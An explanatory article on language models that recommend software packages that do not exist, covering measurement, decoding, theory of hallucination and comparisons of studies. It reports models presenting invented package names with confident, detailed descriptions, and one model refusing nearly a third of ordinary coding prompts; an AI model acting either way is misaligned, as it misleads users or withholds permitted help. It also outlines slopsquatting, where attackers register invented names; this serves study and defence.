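# Overconfident recommendations by language models: invented options, missing options, and how to detect them

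## What can go wrong in a recommended list

People ask large language models to recommend books, products, software and other things, and the models often answer with a short, confident list. The list can include an item that does not exist, omit an item better than any it includes, or sound more certain than its contents justify. These errors are easiest to study in software, because anyone can check whether a package exists by looking up its name in a public index.

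Suppose a user asks a chat model for Python libraries that extract tables from PDF files, and the model returns five names without a caveat: tabula-py, camelot-py, pdfplumber, PyMuPDF and INVENTED-NAME. The last stands for a plausible name that no package has. It is a placeholder because someone could register a realistic name if it were printed here.

Suppose also that exactly eight libraries suit the request, and that Docling is the best of them for this user. The Camelot project's published comparison includes the other seven, and *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (Soric, Manolescu and colleagues, 2025) includes Docling. These eight suitable libraries form the reference set, which is fixed independently of the model's answer.

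| Library | What sets it apart | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tabula (tabula-py) | Java program with a Python wrapper | yes |
| Camelot (camelot-py) | rules by default, neural network optional | yes |
| pdfplumber | access to every character and line on the page | yes |
| PyMuPDF | fast on simple tables with drawn lines | yes |
| gmft | neural network finds and reads the table | no |
| unstructured | splits a whole document into typed elements | no |
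| tablers | very fast, but only for tables with drawn lines | no |
| Docling | separate neural models for finding and rebuilding tables | no |

Precision is the share of listed items that are in the reference set, here 4/5. Recall is the share of the reference set that the answer lists, here 4/8.

Precision does not show whether the model invented a package, because it would also be 4/5 if the fifth entry were a real package for some other job. The package hallucination rate does show this. It divides the number of invented package names by the number of all package names the model gave, which is 1/5 here. Recall counts all eight libraries equally, so replacing pdfplumber with Docling would leave it at 4/8, even though the user would then have the best option. Recall is also limited by the list's length, since even a faultless list of five names would reach only 5/8.

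### Names, registries and tokens

A library is reusable code that a program calls. Its developers publish it as a package, which other people download and install by its registered name. A registry is the public index of these names, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* explains that project names on PyPI must be unique. The installer, pip, can therefore fetch a package from its name alone, as in `pip install pdfplumber`.

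PyPI has about 857,000 registered names and npm about 4.2 million, according to Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Anyone with an email address can add another, and neither registry reviews a first upload. A registry entry therefore proves little more than that somebody registered the name. Even the PyPI page for an ordinary package, such as *Camelot*, carries a warning that PyPI cannot guarantee the quality, security or suitability of what it distributes.

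Code calls an installed library by its import name, which can differ from the package name. For example, a user installs the image library Pillow but writes `import PIL`, because Pillow began as an offshoot of an older library, PIL, and kept PIL's import name so that existing users could switch easily. PyPI does not enforce any link between the two names. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* warns against installing a package merely because its name appears in an import statement, because the package with that name may be a different one, possibly malicious.

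Two libraries in the PDF example have a similar problem. An answer that drops the suffix -py names the right library but the wrong package. Camelot's *Installation* page gives the package name as camelot-py, while the package registered as plain Camelot is a toolkit for building desktop business applications. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up tabula on PyPI and found a formatter for plain-text tables, last released in November 2012; the PDF extractor is tabula-py.

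The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the program appends that token to the text and repeats the step. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as the rule that always picks the most likely token. Other rules pick at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour likely tokens. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

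Suppose three tokens could follow "pdf", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. No step checks the name against a registry. Greedy decoding makes the output more repeatable, including any invented name that the most likely tokens spell.

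The probabilities come from training on a large body of text, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model that the company released on 1 September 2026. piwheels' *camelot-py* page dates version 2.0.0 to 4 June 2026, so Haiku 4.5 cannot have learned about that version in training. It can still receive the information through retrieval, in which other software looks up documents or registry records and gives them to the model before it answers.

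### Three failures that can occur separately

The five-name answer has three problems. It includes an invented option, meaning a recommended item that did not exist when the model named it. It omits Docling. It is also overconfident, meaning it expresses more confidence than the share of its claims that are true would justify. A reader who takes its unqualified wording at face value will believe that all five packages exist, but only four do.

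Each of these failures can occur without the others. If a model lists all eight libraries plus INVENTED-NAME and adds that the ninth name may not exist, its precision is 8/9 and its recall is 8/8. The only failure is the invented name. The model could instead list four real libraries and mention that others, perhaps better ones, exist. Its precision would then be 4/4 and its recall 4/8, and the only failure would be the missing options.

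An answer can be overconfident even when its list has perfect precision and recall. Suppose it names all eight libraries and no others, but states flatly that every one of them can read scanned pages. According to Camelot, three of them (Tabula, pdfplumber and tablers) cannot. A correct answer doesn't prove that its confidence was justified either, since a confident guess is sometimes right. Checking that requires comparing confidence with accuracy over many answers.

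Researchers differ on which packages count as "invented". In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from early 2024 or before and counted any name missing from their master list of registered packages. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts packages first registered after the model's cutoff, because the model could not have trained on them. Churilov compares the package's registration date with when the model produced the name, and finds that five newer models invent 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mention.

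The difference matters when a model with a July 2025 cutoff names, in May 2026, a package that first appeared that March. *Importing Phantoms* would class this as a hallucination and Churilov would not. Churilov's rule is more natural for someone deciding what to install, because the package was available. But the model's description of the package can't be trusted, since without retrieval the model matched its name only by coincidence.

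### Which errors a user can see

An invented name can fail the first time someone tries to use it. When pip cannot find a package, it stops with the message "No matching distribution found". The Digital Research Alliance of Canada explains in its help pages that this means pip found nothing to satisfy the requested name, version or compatibility tags. A real package with no release for the user's system can produce the same message, so the error is a good reason to check the name but does not prove that the model made it up.

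When a model recommends the wrong package name, installing it often produces no error because a package with that name exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes 385 runs with coding models on local machines, in which a detector classed 179 of 823 package names as hallucinated. About half of the 179 were already on PyPI, among them pil, faiss, tabula and haystack. The detector flagged these registered names because their metadata looked suspicious, so they should not all be counted as attacks, and at least tabula and haystack belong to unrelated older projects. Still, a user who mistook one of them for the better-known project would install the wrong code without seeing an error. The lack of an error also helps attackers who register names that models invent and wait for people to install them, a practice known as slopsquatting.

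An omission never produces an error message. The user installs pdfplumber, it runs, and it returns some tables. If it misses others, the user may well conclude that the PDFs are difficult, with nothing on the screen to point them to Docling. Soric and colleagues found that, on scientific papers typeset with LaTeX, pdfplumber had an F1 score of 0.24 at locating tables and Docling had 0.90. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, counted here over tables on pages. For a user with such papers, the omission probably does more damage than an invented name that fails to install and wastes a minute.

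Overconfidence is the hardest problem to spot in a single answer because models present true and false entries in the same tone. Spracklen and colleagues note that the assured wording around fabricated package names gives readers no cue to doubt them. Detail doesn't show that an entry is real either. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reproduces a response in which a model gives a usage example, configuration options and a security tip for a package that does not exist.

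### What "best" requires

We can say that the list omits the best option only if we state the criteria and the date. For example, a user might have scientific PDFs in varied layouts, all with machine-readable text, want open-source software that runs without a graphics processor, and care more about accuracy than speed. Soric and colleagues tested fifteen methods on four collections of such documents and scored the whole job, from finding a table to reproducing its structure and contents. On one of their combined scores, Docling ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 across the collections, Camelot from 0.13 to 0.68, PyMuPDF from 0.17 to 0.62, and pdfplumber from 0.12 to 0.54.

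This is good evidence for preferring Docling to those three, but it does not establish the order of all eight, because the benchmark omits tabula-py, unstructured and tablers and scores Table Transformer, the neural network that gmft runs, by a different measure. Docling's first place among the eight is therefore an assumption of the example.

The ranking changes with the user's needs. On geological reports mostly written in Word, the simple rule-based libraries located tables almost as well as Docling, with PyMuPDF scoring 0.85 and Camelot 0.83 against Docling's 0.86. A user with a graphics processor might prefer MonkeyOCR, a model outside the eight, which scored 0.97 at locating tables in the LaTeX papers where Docling scored 0.90. A company that sells closed-source software may have to rule out PyMuPDF, whose free licence carries open-source obligations. If throughput matters most, tablers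 looks strong. In Camelot's own test on 67 PDFs, tablers took 1.5 seconds and scored an F1 of 0.750, while Camelot's slower setting took 101 seconds and scored 0.778. Camelot's developers ran that test with their own metrics, so Camelot's small lead in quality deserves some caution, though the difference in speed is too large for that to matter much.

Rankings also go out of date. Camelot's maintainers put a "last verified" date under each tool in their comparison, in most cases 21 May 2026, and they have dropped two tools whose last releases came out in 2014 and 2017. A user who asks in October 2026 presumably wants the best library available then, but a model that answers without retrieval can only rank libraries it learned about in training, and Haiku 4.5's training cutoff is July 2025.

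## How a model produces the name of a library that does not exist

When a model recommends a package without retrieval, it usually generates tokens that spell a name that occurred often in its training text. Sometimes the tokens spell a name that fits the request and follows naming conventions but belongs to no published package.

### From the request to the name

When a user asks for Python libraries that extract tables from PDF files, the request becomes part of the text that the model continues. Its words raise the probability of tokens that often occur near them, such as "pdf", "table" and "extract". The mention of Python also makes names that look like Python packages more likely. These are often lower-case words run together or joined by a hyphen, perhaps with "py" at one end. After writing "pdf", the model may add "plumber", which completes the name of a real package, or another ending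 that suits a PDF tool, which may produce the name of a package that does not exist. The model generates the next token in the same way in both cases.

The invented package name react-codeshift is safe to print because a security researcher registered it as an empty package in January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traced the name to a change made to a public code repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 sets of instructions for coding agents, which a language model had written and no one appears to have reviewed. At least two included commands to run react-codeshift, with file paths laid out like those of real tools.

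Two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, have similar names. The first runs codemods, which are scripts that rewrite source code, and the second is a collection of codemods for React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. Eriksen concludes that a model fused the two names. Socket's *react-codemod* page describes the collection as scripts for use with JSCodeshift, so text about one package will often mention the other.

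Suppose a model has written "react-code" and the next token is either "shift" (as in jscodeshift), with a probability of 0.55, or "mod" (as in react-codemod), with a probability of 0.45. These numbers are made up. Greedy decoding always picks "shift", completing the name "react-codeshift", which no one had published, even though each piece follows a pattern found in real text.

The fusion is an inference from the spelling, because nobody observed the model producing the name and Eriksen does not identify the model. The inference is still convincing because the commands were meant to do what the two real packages do together.

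### Names from other languages and from import statements

Some of the Python package names that models invent are real package names in other programming languages. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the full paper on a test of 16 models, compared 76,489 invented Python names with the registries of other languages. Of these names, 8.7% were in npm, the JavaScript registry, and fewer than 1% were in eight other registries combined. Some of the npm matches may be coincidences, because npm is so large that a made-up name has a fair chance of matching one of its packages. Only 133 of the names belonged to packages that had once been on PyPI and had since disappeared, so out-of-date knowledge explains almost none of the inventions.

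A model can also give an import name where the user needs a package name, such as PIL instead of Pillow. Training text probably makes this mistake more likely, because a program has to import the libraries it uses but doesn't have to contain the commands that installed them. In the answers that Spracklen and colleagues collected, install commands appeared only 7% of the time.

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) report a similar confusion in newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. Developers in the programming language Rust publish code in units called crates, and a module is a named section inside a crate. About 45% of the invented crates they counted were existing modules that the model had treated as crates, such as `thread` from Rust's standard library. They judged that 38.9% of the other invented names that came up more than ten times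 came from another language or platform, such as Python or Windows.

These figures probably overstate the models' mistakes. Zheng and colleagues used pattern matching to pull crate names out of the code, and five of their ten most frequent "crates" are ordinary Rust types with a stray t in front, such as `thashset` for HashSet. The extraction seems to have added the t, since a model is unlikely to write it so often. Another example, `myenum`, looks like a type defined in the program itself. Models may well confuse modules with crates, but 45% is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

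### Why a model cannot work out which names exist

A model can learn from naming conventions what a package name looks like, but not which plausible names are registered. For example, the packages for Tabula and Camelot end in -py and pdfplumber does not, and nobody could predict this from what the three libraries do. Whether a plausible name was published is therefore an arbitrary fact that a model can learn only from text that contains it. A little-used package may appear in the training data once or not at all, and the data will hardly ever include a statement that a particular name does not exist.

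Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of problem mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their argument concerns base models, which have only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict a large body of text. Developers later turn base models into chat assistants through further training.

The argument starts from a yes-or-no task. The model receives a plausible statement that is equally likely to be a valid one from the training distribution or a false one picked at random, and it has to tell which. Its answer comes from its own probabilities: it accepts the statement if it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

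err ≥ 2 × err_yn − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the base model generates a false statement, err_yn is its error rate on the yes-or-no task, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

For example, suppose a model gets 10% of the yes-or-no questions wrong, there are a hundred false statements for every valid one, and δ is 0.02. The model must then generate false statements at least 0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 17% of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made such a simple improvement.

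### Facts seen only once

The best-known part of the argument applies this result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the other questions. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's. The training examples contain right answers and "I don't know", but no wrong answers. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples.

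The singleton rate estimates how much the training data have missed. Suppose someone draws ten birthday facts from a large supply and gets Ann's four times, Ben's four times, and Cal's and Dee's once each. The singleton rate is 2/10. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing takes this as the chance that the next fact drawn will be about someone new. A base model that imitates the supply will also state birthdays for people it has not seen about 20% of the time. It can only guess these among 365 dates, so about 20% of its statements will be false.

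Ten examples are far too few for a guarantee. For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, but 100 million guarantee 18.0%. The guarantee is close to the best possible, because the paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in the second case.

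The theorem extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates the earlier result and points out that, without an assumption about how probability is spread over the facts, the bound weakens as the training text grows relative to the number of unseen statements, and eventually guarantees nothing.

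Package recommendations only partly fit these assumptions. Package names are not random, since a name that follows the conventions is more likely to exist than a string of arbitrary letters. A request can also have several right answers. The PDF request has eight, so a model that has learned only about pdfplumber can still answer correctly. Even if someone counted the packages that appear once in a model's training data, they could not use the theorem to calculate a package hallucination rate from that count.

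There is reason to expect models to invent more library names where their training data are thin, and Spracklen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. All 16 models in their study invented Python packages more often when the prompt came from questions or packages that had been popular in the past year. The models had probably seen less text about these.

Kalai and colleagues note that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by looking up answers in a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because such a program would not be calibrated in their sense, and a chat assistant does not have to be calibrated either. They attribute the guessing that remains in chat models largely to tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

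### Whether models can tell that a name is unfamiliar

To decline to answer at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in three small open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

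They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown ones. Some features responded almost exclusively to known entities, and others almost exclusively to unknown ones, across all four categories. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature.

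To test whether these features affect what a model writes, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them while putting 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer produce this feature, it declined much less often.

Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent an answer to a question it otherwise declined. One such question was about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

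An invented package name such as react-codeshift might create the same false familiarity, because its parts are common in programming text. The name might activate known-entity features, and the model would then describe the package as if it were real. This is a conjecture, since Ferrando and colleagues did not test package names, and one of their examples is evidence against it. The made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" also consists of familiar words in a familiar pattern, yet it activated the unknown-entity feature.

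In these experiments, the question already contained the name, and the features appeared on the name's last token. A model that recommends a library has to write the name itself, so such a signal would appear only after the name is in the answer. The signal could still lead the model to add a warning.

A model's errors may be partly predictable before it starts to answer. In the chat model Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that, measured just before the answer began, partly separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Its AUROC was 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

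Spracklen and colleagues tested package names, but only by questioning the models. They took real and invented names that four models had produced and asked each model whether the names were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek correctly judged more than 75% of the names they had produced, while CodeLlama called most names valid whether they were or not. Some models can therefore reject invented names that they wrote themselves if asked directly. This suggests that they don't fully use what they have learned about valid names when they write a recommendation.

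### Why the same invented names come back

A model that favours a real library name can still produce an invented one, because it samples tokens randomly and occasionally picks an unlikely one. To test whether this explains invented names, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times on their models from 2023 and early 2024. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten reruns and 39% in none.

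There must be some invented names that a model almost always gives in response to a prompt and others that it almost never repeats. If every invented name had the same probability of coming back in each rerun, that probability would have to be about 0.92 for 43% of them to come back all ten times, because 0.92 to the tenth power is about 0.43. But then fewer than one name in ten billion would be absent from all ten reruns, whereas 39% were. Sampling noise is a reasonable explanation only for the names that almost never come back.

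Spracklen and colleagues do not give the temperature of the reruns. In their main test it was 0.7 when the models wrote code and 0.01 when they listed packages. At 0.01, decoding is nearly greedy, and two tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02. If the reruns used the same settings, the low temperature explains some of the repetition. Noise would still not explain the invented names, because nearly greedy decoding almost never picks an unlikely token. A name that recurs under it must be made of tokens with the highest probability, or very close to it. The mistake is then in the probabilities, so reducing randomness will not remove it.

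Their temperature tests support this. The hallucination rates of the OpenAI models rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, so these models invented names nearly as often with almost no randomness. The rates then climbed steeply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 2. Open-source models, tested at temperatures up to 5, gave more invented names than real ones at the highest settings. Randomness can cause inventions, but it seems to account for few of them at the usual settings of 0.7 to 1.

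The team also tried three decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, and min-p drops any token that is too improbable compared with the most likely one. The hallucination rate rose by 1.16% on average under these rules, which suggests that unlikely tokens are not the main cause of the inventions.

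For Rust, Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect of temperature between 0 and 2 in four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their method may mistake types defined in the program itself for inventions, and those types would appear at any temperature.

Different models seldom invent the same name. In Spracklen and colleagues' test of 16 models, 81% of the invented names each appeared in only one model's output. This makes sense if small differences in probability decide which name a model writes. A model that gave "mod" 0.55 and "shift" 0.45 after "react-code" would write the real name, "react-codemod", every time under greedy decoding.

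### How closely invented names resemble real ones

Misspelling explains only a minority of the invented Python names. Spracklen and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each invented name into the nearest real one (the Levenshtein distance). Zheng and colleagues did the same for Rust, leaving out the modules that models had treated as crates.

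| Edits to the nearest real name | Python (Spracklen and colleagues) | Rust (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 13.4% | 40.8% |
| 3 to 5 | 37.9% | 45.7% |
| 6 or more | 48.6% | 13.5% |

In Rust, a third of the invented names lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name had. Zheng and colleagues think Rust's more uniform naming conventions may explain why its invented names are closer to real ones. The study's extraction problems may also have affected these figures, so the Python results deserve more weight.

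An invented name can be many edits from any real package name and still be built from parts of real names. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that invented names ten or more edits from any real package, about 20% of the total, probably share no theme with a real one. But edit distance compares characters and does not detect borrowed parts. The name react-codeshift consists entirely of pieces of react-codemod and jscodeshift, yet it is five edits from the first and six from the second. A fusion of longer names could easily be ten edits from both.

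### A faulty boundary between real and invented names

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, argue that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for Python packages that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. The model named two real packages, cffi and iris, and two invented ones, one built on the centre's initials and the other starting with "py". It had evidently learned some valid names, but Liu and colleagues say it could not reliably tell valid names from plausible alternatives in the context of that task. This is close to the yes-or-no task in Kalai and colleagues' proof, where a model that is bad at telling valid statements from false ones must also generate false ones.

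Liu and colleagues edited three small open models to correct the boundary. For each model, they collected prompts where more than half of the answers contained an invented package. They used 50 of these prompts to train small additions to a few of the model's weight matrices, making the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. On the held-out prompts, the share of invented packages fell from 44% to 15% on average. Since the training did not include those prompts, it probably reduced a general tendency to invent names and did more than suppress particular ones.

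The edited models may have improved because they became better at telling real names from invented ones, or because they learned to fall back on well-known packages. Liu and colleagues counted any existing package as valid, whether or not it suited the task, so their results fit both explanations. The improvement was much smaller when the edited models wrote code instead of recommending packages, with the share of invented packages falling by only 12.8% from its original level.

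## How often recommended packages do not exist, and how this is counted

The five newer models that Churilov tested invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named, while many open models from 2023 and early 2024 invented 15% or more in an earlier test. These percentages depend heavily on how researchers collect and check the names and what they divide by, so two studies can report quite different rates for similar behaviour.

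### From a prompt to a rate

Researchers give a model a set of prompts, extract the package names from its answers, look up each name in a registry, and divide the number of missing names by some total.

Spracklen and colleagues took half of their prompts from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, using the questions with the most votes in each of 240 topics. For the other half, they gave a language model the official descriptions of thousands of popular packages and had it write a programming task from each one. Every task written this way has at least one suitable package, but a Stack Overflow question may not need any.

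Extracting the package names is difficult because code seldom includes install commands. Spracklen and colleagues collected names in three ways. They searched the answers for install commands, showed the model its own code and asked which packages it required, and repeated the original prompt and asked which packages would help. Almost all the names came from the two follow-up questions. For GPT-4 Turbo in Python, install commands supplied only 1,381 of 76,313 names. Churilov instead took names from install commands and import statements in the code itself, and *Importing Phantoms* used only the import statements.

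The lookup can also go wrong. Suppose a model writes a program for the PDF task that correctly imports json, camelot and pdfplumber. The json module is part of Python's standard library, so PyPI has no package of that name and a simple lookup counts it as invented. The lookup counts camelot as real, but only because the unrelated desktop toolkit has that name. Of the three, pdfplumber is the only one that the lookup matches to the package the program uses.

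### Three ways to calculate the rate

The package hallucination rate is a rate per mention, calculated by dividing the number of invented names by the number of all names, counting repeats. A rate per prompt is the average, across prompts, of the share of names in each answer that are invented. A rate per generation is the share of generations (single answers from the model) that contain at least one invented name.

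Suppose a model answers four prompts once each and refuses the last.

| Prompt | Names given | Invented names | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| D (refused) | 0 | 0 | 0% by convention |

The rate per mention is 5/20, or 25%. The rate per prompt is the average of 50, 0, 10 and 0, which is 15%. The rate per generation is 2/4, or 50%, because two of the four answers contain an invented package. If the researchers left out the refusal, the rate per mention would stay at 25%, but the rate per prompt would rise to 20% and the rate per generation to 67%.

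The rates per mention and per prompt can differ just as much in real data. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was asked for Rust packages, 63.1% of the names it gave were invented when counted per mention, but 39.8% when counted per prompt. The rate per mention was higher because it gives long lists more weight, and the model's longer lists contained a larger share of invented names.

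Readers need the rate per mention to decide whether to trust a particular name, and the rate per generation to decide whether to run a whole answer. Neither rate can be calculated exactly from the other. If each name independently had a 5% chance of being invented, 23% of five-name lists would contain at least one invented name. The true figure is probably lower, because some prompts lead to many more invented names than others, which concentrates them in fewer lists.

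### Models from 2023 and early 2024

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the registry lists. Some missing names appeared more than once, leaving 205,474 distinct ones. The average rate of missing names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

The 19.7% figure pools all the package names, so models that listed more names count for more. The published tables confirm that the two averages give equal weight to each model's result in each language. The commercial group consisted of only three models, all from OpenAI. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript. The open model CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.1% and 35.7%.

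All 16 models invented Python packages more often on recent topics. Spracklen and colleagues report an average difference of 10% but don't make clear whether they mean percentage points. In one sentence, they write that older topics produced more inventions. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts three other passages in their paper, and Churilov also found more inventions on recent topics when he gave the prompts to newer models. Those models' rate of invented packages per mention was 2.28% on older Stack Overflow questions and 3.10% on recent ones. On tasks written from package descriptions, it was 4.79% for older topics and 5.44% for recent ones.

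"Recent" means 2023 in these prompts, well before the training cutoff of a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so Churilov's models could have been trained on text about these topics. A likelier explanation is that the recent prompts concern less established packages, and even a new model was probably trained on less text about them.

### Other languages

*Importing Phantoms* compares 11 models in three programming languages by the share of answers with at least one invented package. The averages were 14.7% for JavaScript, 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust. Rates varied widely between models. NVIDIA's further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B invented a package in 0.2% of its JavaScript answers, while IBM's Granite 3.0 8B did so in 46.2% of its Python answers. GPT-4o's rates were 1.8% for JavaScript, 3.5% for Python and 11.0% for Rust. Larger models generally had lower rates, with a correlation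 of −0.59 between rate and the logarithm of model size.

These rates come from only 13 tasks, phrased in seven ways and repeated five times. Several are obscure, such as drawing a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a desktop computer from the 1970s. The study also counts packages newer than a model's training cutoff as invented. Its averages are therefore a poor guide to how often everyday requests produce an invented package, but the differences between models on the same tasks are still informative.

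Zheng and colleagues gave six models 2,794 Rust programming tasks. They classed 22.2% of 48,494 references to crates as invented, with rates from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus. If about 45% of the references classed as invented were real modules, as in the analysis described earlier, only about 12% of all references named something that did not exist at all, and extraction errors account for some of those.

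Churilov also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 5.6% of Python names and 2.7% of JavaScript names. It may well be worse at Rust, which is less common in training data, but the counting problems could explain much of the gap. An invented crate in Rust code is less immediately dangerous than an invented name in an install command because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, Rust's tools download a crate only if the developer also declares it in a separate file.

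### Models released by March 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models, which answered without retrieval. The results below come from version 4 of his paper, dated November 2026, which covers 199,840 generations. The first three percentage columns show rates per mention.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Per generation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
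| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The rates per generation are lower than the rates per mention because many answers contain no package names. Haiku 4.5, for example, gave roughly 30,000 names in 39,969 answers. Its rate per mention is lower than every other model's by more than chance would explain. The differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini could be due to chance.

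Refusals make the models harder to compare. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per generation, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. A refusal contains no package names, so it doesn't affect the rate per mention, but it lowers the rate per generation because it counts as an answer with no invented packages. Without the refusals, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per generation rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, higher than Haiku's and DeepSeek's.

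That adjustment does not make the comparison fair, because the prompts GPT-5.4-mini answered may differ from those it refused. If it mostly refused prompts where it would have invented packages, its rate per mention is too low as well. Churilov also counts empty answers and the answer "none" as refusals, though some of these may have been sensible, since not every Stack Overflow question needs code. He ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and did not test whether it would refuse less often at a higher one.

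### Whether models have improved

Churilov considers the newer models on par with the best commercial models of 2024, partly because Haiku's 3.63% is close to GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. But the 3.59% covers only Python. All five newer models have higher rates than GPT-4 Turbo in Python and lower rates in JavaScript, where its rate was 4.00%. The two studies also collected package names so differently that gaps of one or two percentage points may not reflect any change in the models.

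There is better evidence that the best open models now invent packages about as often as the best commercial ones. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, has about the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the open models in the earlier test averaged 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 is also far larger than those models were. Small open models still invent many packages. Those that Djire and colleagues tested had rates per mention between 16.1% and 47.9% across four languages.

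Two other results reversed between the tests. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented packages more often in JavaScript (21.3% on average) than in Python (15.8%), while Churilov found more inventions in Python for every model. In Spracklen and colleagues' test, 15 of the 16 models invented Python packages more often when given Stack Overflow questions than when given tasks written from package descriptions. All five of Churilov's models showed the opposite pattern.

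Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming habits better than Python's more varied ones. The way each study collected names may explain the difference between languages at least as well. *Importing Phantoms* tested models from 2024, took names from import statements, and also found more invented names in Python. Djire and colleagues asked models for lists of packages in 2026, and their published counts give 28.4% for JavaScript and 24.7% for Python. In these four studies, regardless of year, JavaScript has the higher rate when researchers ask for lists, and Python has the higher rate when they read the code.

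The wording of the follow-up questions may explain the Stack Overflow result. When Spracklen and colleagues asked which packages would help with a problem, they told the model to begin its reply with the name of a package. Some Stack Overflow questions need no package, but this instruction left no way to say so, and a model may well invent one instead. Churilov read the packages from the code, so a question that needed none could produce none.

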